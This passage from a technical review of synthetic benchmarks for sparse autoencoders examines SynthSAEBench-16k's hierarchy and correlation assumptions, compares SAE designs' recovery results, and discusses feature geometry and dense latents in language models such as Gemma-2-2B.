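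The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence, and it is stricter than it appears from the settings. Firing rates fall slowly from one level of a tree to the next, so the stated rates of four siblings usually add up to more than their parent's. The siblings can't all reach those rates, because only one can fire at a time, and only when the parent does. The compensation in step 2 then makes each child so likely to fire that most parents almost never fire alone.

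If the generator stretches Zipf's law linearly to fit the stated range, its stated rules imply that the average sample has about eight active trees. In nearly nine out of ten of these, a chain of four features fires, from the root to the deepest level. Another four or five active features come from outside the trees. This estimate gives 34 active features in total, 25 of them among the 4,096 most frequent. Both numbers match the averages that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

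In the four-feature absorption experiment, by contrast, the parent fired without its child four times out of five. If a parent always fires with one of its children, an SAE can omit the parent's latent and add the parent's direction to the children's latents with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. SynthSAEBench-16k therefore favors absorption unusually strongly.

The 4,096 most frequent features all belong to trees, and the features outside the trees are the rarest third. An SAE with 4,096 latents therefore deals almost entirely with hierarchical features. The benchmark provides little evidence of how well such an SAE would recover common features that have no parent or children.

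### Results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five designs, with these average scores at an L0 of 25:

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 78% |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 80% |
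| L1 penalty | 0.56 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 84% |

Matryoshka has the best latents by both measures, although it reconstructs the activations slightly worse than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Worse reconstruction is not necessarily a fault, because an SAE that detected the 4,096 most frequent features perfectly and ignored the rest would explain roughly 77% of the variance. Matching Pursuit explains 84%, so part of its reconstruction must come from latents that mix several features or fire when their feature is absent.

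Matryoshka's lead also depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, its F1 is 0.86, compared with 0.82 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and its MCC is slightly below BatchTopK's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute its weaker results at low L0 to latents that have almost stopped firing. They had already modified its auxiliary loss to revive such latents, which helped but didn't solve the problem.

The trees also suit the Matryoshka SAE's nested dictionaries, which have 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The smallest has one latent for each of the 128 roots. The next two have somewhat fewer latents than there are features in the top two levels (640) and the top three levels (2,688), respectively. Nobody would know how to match dictionary sizes to levels in this way for a language model.

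Even the best F1 score, 0.88, is well below what is possible on this data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a logistic regression classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and these classifiers had an average F1 of 0.974. Each classifier applies a cutoff to a single linear projection of the activation, as most SAE encoders do to compute a latent. The main obstacle is therefore that training without labels fails to find the right projections, rather than the form of the encoder.

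### Matching Pursuit and crowded spaces

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features. Fewer dimensions mean more superposition. As superposition increased, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell.

Matching Pursuit can benefit from crowding even if its latents match no feature, as the step-by-step estimate for the 3,200-feature test shows. With 4,096 random latents, 25 steps would remove about a fifth of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions and about three quarters in 256.

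Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, though it doesn't involve memorising the training data, since the generator can always produce new samples. Matching Pursuit does well on its training objective, but that objective favours the wrong dictionary. They suggest that more expressive encoders in general may be prone to this problem, which could explain why simple linear encoders are hard to beat.

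A later method casts doubt on that general explanation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeFOND, which has no encoder. For each activation, BeFOND estimates the probability that each latent is on and repeatedly revises the estimates. If one latent already accounts for part of the activation, BeFOND lowers the probabilities of overlapping latents. Its learning rule is also meant to learn rare features faster.

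BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of superposition that Vafaii and colleagues tested on SynthSAEBench, and its score fell only modestly as superposition increased. Removing the interactions between latents made recovery worse, especially at high overlap. A more expressive way of choosing latents can therefore help recovery. Matching Pursuit's failure may be due more to its greedy search, which fixes each choice before considering the next.

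### How stable are the rankings?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the correlations, the number of shared factors, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. Overall, Matryoshka still had the best latents and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction. The main exception was that the L1 SAE had the best MCC when firing magnitudes varied widely.

The correlation tests cover a narrow range, so the stability is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers raised the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25, but the generator shrinks all the factor weights whenever one feature's weights become too large. With 16,384 features and 25 factors, this should happen at a scale of about 0.125, so the upper half of the range would produce equally strong correlations, typically around 0.08 between two of the Gaussian numbers. Within this range, stronger correlation slightly lowered F1 and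 usually raised explained variance, as one would expect if latents mix correlated features.

The test of the number of factors also used only weak correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number from 1 to 100 and found almost no effect, which they explain by saying that the number changes the pattern of the correlations but not their strength. Under their formula, however, the typical correlation grows with the square root of the number of factors, from about 0.006 to 0.06. The result therefore shows that SAEs are insensitive to weak correlations. The small generators that produced clear mixing used correlations of about 0.4, much stronger than those in either test.

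The deeper trees had two children per parent and six levels below the root, which puts 16,256 of the 16,384 features in trees. None of the reported ablations removes the hierarchy, so they can't show how much of Matryoshka's lead depends on it. The researchers ran the ablations at an L0 of 25, or proportionally less when they lowered the firing rates. At the default settings, Matryoshka's lead in F1 is much larger at an L0 of 25 than at 20.

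Some conclusions change with the generator's settings. When Chanin tested language-model benchmarks on variants of SynthSAEBench, the rank correlation between the Spurious Correlation Removal score and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. The choice of variant therefore affects whether the score looks like an excellent measure of SAE quality or a useless one.

### A rerun with a different winner

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using the four designs from their 3,200-feature test. They measured recovery by the average best-match cosine, with k as the target number of active latents:

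| SAE | Recovery, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 90% | 95% |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 84% | 89% |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 80% | 89% |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 77% | 84% |

TopK comes first, as it did in the 3,200-feature test. This doesn't contradict the benchmark's published results, which don't include plain TopK. Matryoshka's ranking does conflict with them, because it comes last here but has the best latents in the benchmark.

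The difference in metrics could explain Matryoshka's low score, because the best-match score includes features that have no latent and MCC doesn't. Suppose a Matryoshka SAE has 4,096 latents and an MCC of 0.79. The other 12,288 features would have chance matches of about 0.13, so the average over all 16,384 would be about 0.3. Matryoshka's 0.309 and the benchmark's 0.79 could therefore come from SAEs of the same quality.

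But TopK's score can't come from an SAE that narrow. A latent that points equally towards n perpendicular features has a cosine of 1/√n with each. If the features are nearly perpendicular, the average best match for L latents therefore can't be much higher than √(L/16,384). The limit is 0.5 for 4,096 latents and 0.44 for 3,200, the number in the earlier test. A score of 0.825 would need roughly 10,000 latents or more.

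Korznikov and colleagues say only that they used the same architectures and hyperparameters as before. If that means the same ratio of 32 latents per dimension, their SAEs had 24,576 latents, more than enough for every feature. The low scores of the other three designs would then be real failures. Alternatively, the score may be an average over latents instead of features. That would remove the limit, but BatchTopK would then score at least 0.75 in the benchmark and 0.32 in the rerun, and the difference in metrics could no longer explain the gap.

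Differences in training may also matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for their synthetic data and designed a new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka. The rerun used settings from a generator whose activations are only about a sixth as long. A k of 100 is also about three times the true number of active features, which allows more firing than a correct dictionary needs.

TopK could also have a real advantage. Vafaii and colleagues point out that whether a TopK latent fires depends on all the other latents on the same sample. At test time, the other three designs compute each latent from one projection and a fixed cutoff, which can't give the exact probability that a feature is present when features overlap. But the logistic classifiers have the same limitation and still reach an F1 of 0.974, so the limitation can't lower F1 much here.

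Using the same generator is evidently not enough to make results comparable. An SAE design's ranking can depend on width, L0, training recipe and which recovery score is used. Training plain TopK with the benchmark's recipe and scoring every SAE on both metrics would probably resolve most of the conflict. Until then, neither Matryoshka's first place nor its last place is strong evidence about the design.

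### Does failure here predict failure on language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound argument is that SAE designs that fail on SynthSAEBench have "little hope" on real language models. The argument works only if the generator is no harder than a language model in any respect that affects the result. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that more realism would only add difficulty depends on the same condition.

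Their own experiment counts against that claim. Every design except TopK recovered slightly more features with unequal firing rates than with equal ones, and unequal rates are more realistic. SynthSAEBench adds correlation and hierarchy, yet in the benchmark's own results Matryoshka does far better on it than on the 3,200-feature test. SynthSAEBench also has a milder tail and less interference, which evidently matter more than the added correlation and hierarchy.

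SynthSAEBench may also be harder than a language model in some ways. Its parent features rarely fire without a child, which encourages absorption. This could be true of some real features, such as "starts with S", since every token that starts with S is also some particular token, although the model may not have a feature for each one. It seems less likely for topics, since a passage can be about cooking without being about any dish or technique that has its own feature. The benchmark's nearly random directions may also lack useful regularities that SAEs could exploit in a real model's geometry.

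It is also unclear what should count as failure. If anything short of perfect recovery is a failure, the argument rules out every design, because none of the SAEs recovered every feature, and the benchmark can't help anyone choose between designs. If failure means scoring worse than other designs, the argument depends on rankings carrying over to language models. A design could score poorly on SynthSAEBench because of the benchmark's strict trees and still be the best choice for a language model with few such trees.

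Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude from the imperfect scores that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. This conclusion holds for the benchmark, where the hypothesis is true by construction. The scores show that SAEs would have problems even if the hypothesis were true of language models, but not that it is true of them. SAEs for language models could do poorly both because of flaws in the SAEs or their training and because the hypothesis is false.

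The SynthSAEBench paper lists several limitations of the generator. Some features in language models may not be linear directions, and real correlations and hierarchies are more complex than the planted ones. The generator also has no structured feature geometry apart from the overlap that superposition causes. The most important limitation, according to the paper, is "unknown unknowns", meaning properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

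### How good is the evidence from known effects?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the benchmark's realism with five findings about language-model SAEs that also appear in their results:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite mediocre reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents.
- Supervised classifiers detect concepts better than SAE latents do.
- A higher L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
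- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Three of these results provide little evidence about realism. Letting more latents fire would increase recall and lower precision in almost any generator. Supervised classifiers have labels, so they should beat an imperfect SAE on most data. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also had similar scores in the 3,200-feature test, where both failed almost completely.

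The Matryoshka result is more informative because it matches the low absorption that Bussmann and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-2B. But the generator's trees suit the Matryoshka design, and that design came last in the rerun. The Matching Pursuit result is probably the best evidence. The 20-feature tree of Costa and colleagues had suggested that Matching Pursuit would recover features exactly, but it does poorly on SynthSAEBench, as it does on language models. However, Chanin had published the language-model results before the benchmark appeared, so the benchmark didn't predict them.

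BeFOND comes closer to testing whether success on the benchmark carries over to a language model. Vafaii and colleagues, who include Chanin, also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each feature, on SynthSAEBench. BeFOND had the best MCC and F1 and was best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features. They then trained it on Gemma-2-2B alongside BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, using 50 million tokens for each.

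With 524,288 latents, BeFOND was 78.9% accurate at classifying text from a single latent, against 77.4% for Matryoshka, the better of the two. On RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others, BeFOND scored 0.83 against 0.75 for BatchTopK. Its lead in classification was smaller when the classifier could use five latents, and on some measures the ranking changed with SAE width.

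The RAVEL result is hard to interpret because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with decoder directions held close to random values scored as well on RAVEL as ordinary SAEs. The classification result, which covers 113 tasks, is somewhat better evidence. BeFOND led by 1.5 percentage points, and Chanin found that a difference of more than about 0.4 points between two SAEs on this benchmark is unlikely to be evaluation noise.

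Relying on this kind of score is somewhat circular, however, because one of Chanin's reasons for trusting text classification with a few latents is that a synthetic version of it tracks MCC on SynthSAEBench. If the benchmark is unrealistic, that reason disappears. His other reasons don't depend on synthetic data. On Gemma-2-2B, the 113-task version gives nearly the same score on each run and distinguishes clearly between very different SAEs. BeFOND is therefore a real case, though only one, of a method that did well on both SynthSAEBench and a language model. It supports using the benchmark to find promising designs, but not to rule designs out. That would require evidence that designs that do badly on the benchmark also do badly on language models, and Matching Pursuit is the clearest example of this so far.

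## Feature geometry: random directions against the structure of real activations

SynthSAEBench-16k includes correlations and hierarchies among its features but sets the feature directions independently of them, so two features that often fire together are no closer in direction than any other pair. The 3,200-feature test and Plascencia's generator also use random directions. In language models, related features seem to lie closer together than unrelated ones, which could change how hard they are to recover.

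### Why generators draw directions at random

In 2022, Conjecture's researchers gave the usual reason for using random directions, after a reader asked why they hadn't trained a small network to choose the directions instead. They thought such networks place features about as far apart as possible. With 256 dimensions, they replied, "choosing points randomly on the hypersphere achieves approximately the same thing", without the need to train another large matrix.

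How close random directions come to this ideal depends on how crowded the space is. For N directions in D dimensions, the average squared cosine between two of them can't be lower than

(N − D) / (D(N − 1))

while random directions average 1/D. For the 16,384 features and 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench-16k, the minimum is 95% of the random average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do run a short optimisation to push the directions apart, but it can't reduce the average squared overlap by more than 5%.

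The reason applies less well to Conjecture's own data, where there are 512 features in 256 dimensions and the minimum is only half the random average. A network could reach that minimum by arranging the features in opposite pairs, with a cosine of −1 within each pair and 0 between features from different pairs. Another reader suspected that a trained network would do this. Features would then interfere only when both members of a pair fired, whereas in the random arrangement every feature overlaps slightly with nearly all the others.

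The argument also assumes that a network gains by keeping all its features apart, regardless of which ones fire together.

### The largest cosine and the billion features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by taking each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averaging over all N features:

ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ |dᵢ · dⱼ|

SynthSAEBench-16k has a ρ of about 0.15. The SynthSAEBench paper estimates that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would produce a similar value, and calls this a reasonable baseline.

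For random directions, the paper gives an exact formula for ρ and a simple approximation, √(ln N/D). The approximation gives 0.11 for the benchmark, which is clearly too low because the printed formula is missing a factor of √2. The largest of N Gaussian values is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, so the leading term should be √(2 ln N/D), which gives 0.16. The error doesn't affect the billion-feature comparison, which uses the exact formula.

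By that formula, a billion random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a ρ of about 0.13, and reaching 0.15 would take nearly a trillion. Because ρ grows so slowly with the number of features, the comparison gives very little information about how many features the benchmark stands for.

At the benchmark's size, the best possible arrangement would have a much lower ρ than a random one, contrary to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that the two would be essentially the same. A known construction from coding theory fits 33,024 directions into 256 dimensions with no absolute cosine above 0.0625. The benchmark's 16,384 features could therefore have less than half their present ρ, even with a third of the dimensions. Random directions are close to the best arrangement for average overlap, but not for the largest overlap.

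### Why the largest cosine doesn't determine interference

A feature's closest neighbour is usually inactive. The average feature in SynthSAEBench-16k fires on about 0.2% of samples, so a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.15 and an average firing rate contributes only about a thousandth of the interference variance. Nearly all the rest comes from small overlaps with other active features.

By the earlier estimate, √(k/D), this interference has a standard deviation of about 0.21 times a typical feature's magnitude. A model with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have the same amount of interference if about 102 features were active at a time, regardless of how many features it had in total.

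The total number of features has a separate effect that ρ also doesn't capture. Each inactive feature is another chance of a false alarm. If the interference has a standard deviation of 0.21, keeping false alarms to about one per sample requires a cutoff of 0.81 with 16,384 features and 1.26 with a billion. The second cutoff is higher than the reading from a typical active feature. An SAE with a few thousand latents avoids most of these false alarms because it doesn't read every feature, but it also misses most of the features.

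An encoder can also remove the effect of a particular neighbour B on its reading of feature A by using a direction tilted away from B. If A and B have a cosine of ρ, this multiplies the interference from everything else by about 1/√(1 − ρ²). That interference rises by only 1% when ρ is 0.15, but more than doubles when ρ is 0.9.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes firing into account. Their "effective interference" between two latents is the product of three quantities:

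cosine × share of samples on which both fire × average product of their strengths when both fire

Two latents with nearly the same direction have no effective interference if they never fire together. Effective interference is positive when the overlap makes the combined reconstruction longer, and negative when the two contributions partly cancel.

They trained SAEs of four designs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 40 active. In a restricted version whose encoder and decoder shared the same directions, the overall squared overlap between latents rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. The latents became less perpendicular overall, but the overlaps that mattered on actual text shrank. A measure such as ρ would not capture that difference.

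### Signs of structure in language models

Costa and Tolooshams found that positive interference outweighed negative interference in ordinary SAEs with separate encoder and decoder directions. On net, interference contributed about 15–25% of the reconstruction's average squared length. With random directions chosen independently of which features fire together, positive and negative interference should nearly cancel.

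This suggests that latents which fire together tend to point in similar directions, but the SAE's design affects the result. Both versions were trained on activations from the same model, yet pairs that often fired strongly together leaned towards positive cosines in the ordinary version and had cosines near zero or below in the restricted one. The SAEs also have no constant term in the decoder, so unless the activations had an average of zero, the latents would have to reproduce that average, which would itself create positive overlap.

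Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give further evidence for clusters in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which latents of an SAE fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped the latents by how often they fired together, then grouped them again using only the cosines between their directions. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance. One group of latents fired mostly on code and mathematics.

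That number rules out chance, but it doesn't measure how tight the clusters are, because with about 16,000 latents even a weak relation would be many standard deviations from chance. Hedging could produce some of the clustering, since latents for positively correlated features may each contain part of the same missing feature.

Li and colleagues measured the variance of an SAE's decoder directions along each of their principal axes, which are perpendicular and ordered by variance. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the variance fell with the axis's rank r as r^-0.47. At that rate, the largest axis would have nine times the variance of the hundredth, and the top ten would hold about a quarter of the variance of the top hundred. The variance of the activations themselves fell even more slowly, so these results don't support the common assumption that a few directions hold most of the variance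 in real activations.

Uneven variance wouldn't prove that directions are structured. The most frequent feature in SynthSAEBench-16k has a nearly random direction, but it fires on 40% of samples with an average magnitude of 5. This gives its direction roughly seven times the average variance. Adding a few dense directions would make the variance even more uneven.

Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms, such as the one in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They found mostly noise among the SAE's latents. They also examined the model's activations for related words, where parallelograms became much clearer after they removed directions unrelated to meaning, one of which mainly tracked word length. These parallelograms are compatible with random feature directions, because if the activation for "queen" is the sum of a "royal" feature and a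 "female" feature, the parallelogram appears whatever directions those features have.

Hierarchies may have their own geometry. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical*, earlier work by Park and colleagues found that parent and child concepts tend to be perpendicular, while concepts at the same level share dimensions and form the corners of shapes such as triangles. A random generator makes parents and children nearly perpendicular, since random directions in 768 dimensions almost always are, but it gives concepts at the same level no special arrangement.

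Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, emphasised that the days of the week lie in order on a circle. Superposition explains why features have to overlap, but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

### How correlated data shape the directions

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers a partial explanation, using small networks that compress records of which words occur in passages of text. In Wikipedia text, January appears more often with December and February than with August. A network that compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions placed the months on a circle in calendar order without being given that order.

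This arrangement reduces the sum of the squared weights. If every word has to be readable independently of the others, each needs a direction of length about 1, and the sum is about 10,000. If the network instead keeps only the 1,000 dimensions that capture most of the correlated variation, the sum is about 1,000. Related words then share directions, so each can be reconstructed partly from the others. The word "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct by itself, but the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

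The effect depends on how much the network has to compress. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters weakened, but adding weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, restored them. In a simpler test with 12 features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, while those with six to ten arranged them in opposite pairs.

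*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in a different way that correlations shape the geometry. The researchers trained ten small models under each of several patterns of input correlation and checked whether the same pairs of classes had similar cosines in each model. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the agreement was 0.17 when inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 when correlations extended across all classes. The data mostly determined the arrangement when correlations were strong, but without correlations it was largely a matter of chance, much as it is when a generator draws directions at random.

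A generator that makes features strongly dependent but draws their directions at random may therefore combine two assumptions that don't fit together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between features that rarely or never occur together, from structural interference, between features that share dimensions because they are related in the data. In a random generator, the overlap between directions doesn't depend on how the features fire, so either pattern arises only by chance.

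All this evidence about learned directions comes from small networks, and correlation isn't the only source of structure. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also describes a network trained to classify whether one American city lies north-west of another, on data with no repeated pairs of cities. The network's city representations formed a map because it had learned two features, the coordinates, whose values vary from city to city. A generator could reproduce this map with two directions and continuous magnitudes.

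An SAE might not describe such a map by its coordinates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* reports that SAEs cover continuous shapes with many local, partly redundant latents. A cluster of similar latents may therefore represent only a few continuous features. A synthetic data generator that copied the cluster as many separate features would then misrepresent the model.

### Would realistic geometry make recovery harder or easier?

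Near-duplicate directions would make features harder to recover. Suppose three features never fire together and have pairwise cosines of 0.9. A single latent along their average direction would reproduce 93% of their squared strength, so giving each feature its own latent would help an SAE little. If the three were perpendicular, a single latent would reproduce only 33%.

The best-match score would not detect this failure, because the shared latent has a cosine of 0.97 with each of the three features. An evaluation that uses a generator with tight clusters would therefore need MCC, or a test of whether each latent fires for the right member of the cluster.

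Overlap between features that fire together could help detect them. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.3 and magnitudes of 1, and other interference has a standard deviation of 0.21. With a cutoff of 0.7, projecting the activation onto A's direction misses about 8% of A's firings when B is off, but only 0.2% when B is on. However, B alone triggers a false alarm about 3% of the time, compared with 0.04% without the overlap. Whether the overlap helps or harms detection overall depends on how often B fires without A.

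Overlap also weakens one incentive for absorption. When parent and child are perpendicular, absorption lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. With a cosine of 0.3 between them, the combined latent has to fire more strongly, so the penalty falls only to 1.61. If parents and children in language models really are nearly perpendicular, overlap does little to reduce this incentive.

A feature arrangement that helps the model may not help an SAE. In the word networks, "Beatles" could be reconstructed from its context because the network devoted little of its capacity to it. Such a feature adds little variance to the activations, so learning it does little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* leaves SAE tests on these networks to future work, so the balance between the two effects is unknown.

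### Has anyone varied the geometry alone?

No published experiment seems to have varied only the arrangement of directions in a large generator. The benchmark's ablation varied the number of dimensions, which changed how much features overlap, but the directions stayed nearly random.

The closest test is the 20-feature tree in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, where recovery got worse as sibling features became more similar. The paper scored errors within a level separately from errors between levels. The L1 and BatchTopK SAEs recovered the angles within a level more accurately, while Matryoshka produced less false overlap between levels.

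Geometry can therefore affect recovery, and the effect depends on the SAE design. But the siblings in this tree never fire together, so their effective interference is zero at every cosine. The experiment tests whether an SAE can tell near-duplicates apart, and it can't reveal any benefit from overlap between features that fire together.

A better test would keep the firings and magnitudes of SynthSAEBench-16k but replace its directions with clustered ones. In one version, features that often fire together would share a cluster. In the other, the same directions would be shuffled at random among features of similar frequency and magnitude. Both versions would have the same cosines between directions, including the same ρ, so any difference in recovery would come from how well the clusters match which features fire together.

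## Dense directions: signals active on most tokens

Most of the planted features described so far are inactive on most samples. But SAEs trained on language models contain some latents that fire on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) called a latent dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens, and asked whether such latents reflect something in the model or a flaw in SAE training.

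Dense latents are few, but they take up a lot of the SAE's capacity. At the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents of one kind, which made up 20% of all dense latents at that layer. That implies about 105 dense latents among the SAE's 16,384 latents. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so an average of more than ten are active per token.

A latent's density also depends on the text used to measure it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies the 10% cutoff to text in one language at a time. A latent for French could easily be active on more than 10% of tokens in French text but on fewer than 10% in a mixture of languages.

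### Do dense latents come from the model?

Sun and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the directions of one SAE's dense latents, removed it from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that were not dense. The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. This held for SAEs with 16,384 latents and with 32,768. Training the original SAEs for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

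If SAEs produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have formed replacements elsewhere. The result is therefore good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the model has a dense signal in those directions, because many sparse features might share a component along one direction. Their sum would then vary on every token, and removing the direction would also remove the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of this kind.

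Purely sparse data can also produce dense latents. In Plascencia's SAEs, far more latents fired per sample than there were active features, so many of those latents were probably dense.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different starting points find the same dense space but different latents within it. A continuous signal would produce this result. If two dense directions have independent Gaussian coefficients with equal spread, any other perpendicular pair in the same plane describes the data equally well, so the data don't determine which pair an SAE learns. If it learned a pair rotated by 45 degrees, each latent would have a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest planted direction, even though the SAE had found the plane exactly. A recovery test with dense directions should therefore compare whole subspaces.

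In Song and colleagues' results on Pythia-160M, the most frequent latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between runs, which seems to conflict with this. But that group included latents that fired on as few as 2.7% of tokens, so it may have contained few dense ones.

### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B into six kinds, using an automated test for each:

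| Kind | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Which of two topics in the passage is current | Over 75% of the changes in topic caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of encoder weight in the ten directions the output layer uses least |
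| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

These six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents.

Nullspace latents have directions that contribute almost nothing directly to the model's output, but they can still affect its predictions. Before the output layer, the model rescales each activation according to its length. A large component along one of these directions makes the activation longer, so the rescaling shrinks the other components and makes the next-token prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the signal along one such latent, the predictions became more certain. The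 effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed.

The context-binding latents fit the standard generator worst. A pair of them seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair and asked another language model which topic the continuation matched. When given examples from the same passage as a guide, the judge rated at most about 5% of cases unclear for the best pairs, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other passages. These directions may have no fixed meaning, unlike planted directions, which always stand for the same feature. However, the researchers could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

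The types of dense latents change with depth. Latents that track sentence and paragraph position are prominent before layer 10, and latents for meaningful words are also common in early layers. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and alphabet latents become dense only at the last layer. The share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The space the dense latents span is similar within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, but differs between those groups. A generator with one fixed dense part could therefore represent only a limited range of layers.

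In *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers at Anthropic also gave plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder. This kind of network uses sparse latents to predict the outputs of a model's layers instead of reconstructing its activations. Several of the six latents concerned grammar or punctuation. The transcoder had 30 million latents, so the researchers were surprised that it had not split these dense ones into sparser ones.

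### Adding a dense part to the generator

A generator can represent signals like these with one more term:

x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + Uh + b + ε

Each of the r columns of the matrix U is a dense direction, and r is much smaller than the number of dimensions. The vector h holds one coefficient for each direction. These coefficients vary continuously, can be positive or negative, and are almost never zero. The offset b includes their averages, so h contains only the variation around them.

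The term Uh fits a position signal well, because every token has a position and the value changes gradually. It also fits the few coordinates that are much larger than the rest in many language models. For these coordinates, b represents any constant value shared by all tokens, and Uh represents the variation around it. Uh can also represent continuous variation along several directions at once, even if no single direction has a clear meaning.

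Some dense latents don't need the extra term. The alphabet latents that Sun and colleagues list as dense fire on 11–16% of tokens, and a generator could reproduce them with ordinary features that fire often. The 3,200-feature test had no features that frequent. If SynthSAEBench-16k stretches Zipf's law linearly to fit its range of firing rates, about 15 of its features have stated rates above 10%. But even the most common feature is inactive 60% of the time and never negative.

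The best evidence for signed directions comes from latents that fire more often. Sun and colleagues found that most latents active on over 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. An SAE would represent one signed quantity with such a pair. Anthropic found no opposite pairs in the transcoder, but there was no particular reason to expect them, because a transcoder latent describes a step in the model's computation.

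### What an SAE does with the dense part

Take one dense direction u with a coefficient h that is positive half the time. As for any feature with both signs, the SAE needs one latent along u and another along −u. Each fires on about half the samples, and nearly every sample uses one of them. (The SAE could instead shift its decoder bias so that a single latent always stays positive, but that latent would fire on every sample.)

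With ten dense directions, the SAE needs 20 latents, and about ten of them fire at a time. If L0 is 30, those ten are a third of the active latents.

The share of active latents used for dense signals depends on how strong those signals are. Suppose 30 sparse features of magnitude 1 are active on each sample, each dense coefficient has a standard deviation of 3, and the experimenter sets L0 to 30 to match the number of sparse features. If the SAE ignores dense coefficients smaller than 0.5, it uses about nine latents for the dense signals and has 21 left for the 30 sparse features. That L0 is too low, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix correlated features.

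The dense part also distorts explained variance. In this example, the dense part contributes 90 units of variance and the sparse features about 30, so an SAE that reproduced only the dense part would explain 75% of the variance without finding any of the sparse features.

Detecting the sparse features is less of a problem. In 768 dimensions, the dense part adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.34 to a simple projection onto a feature's direction, compared with 0.20 from the other sparse features. But an encoder can remove the dense error by projecting onto a direction perpendicular to all ten dense ones, which loses only about 1.3% of the feature's squared length. The dense part therefore causes problems mainly by taking up places in the reconstruction.

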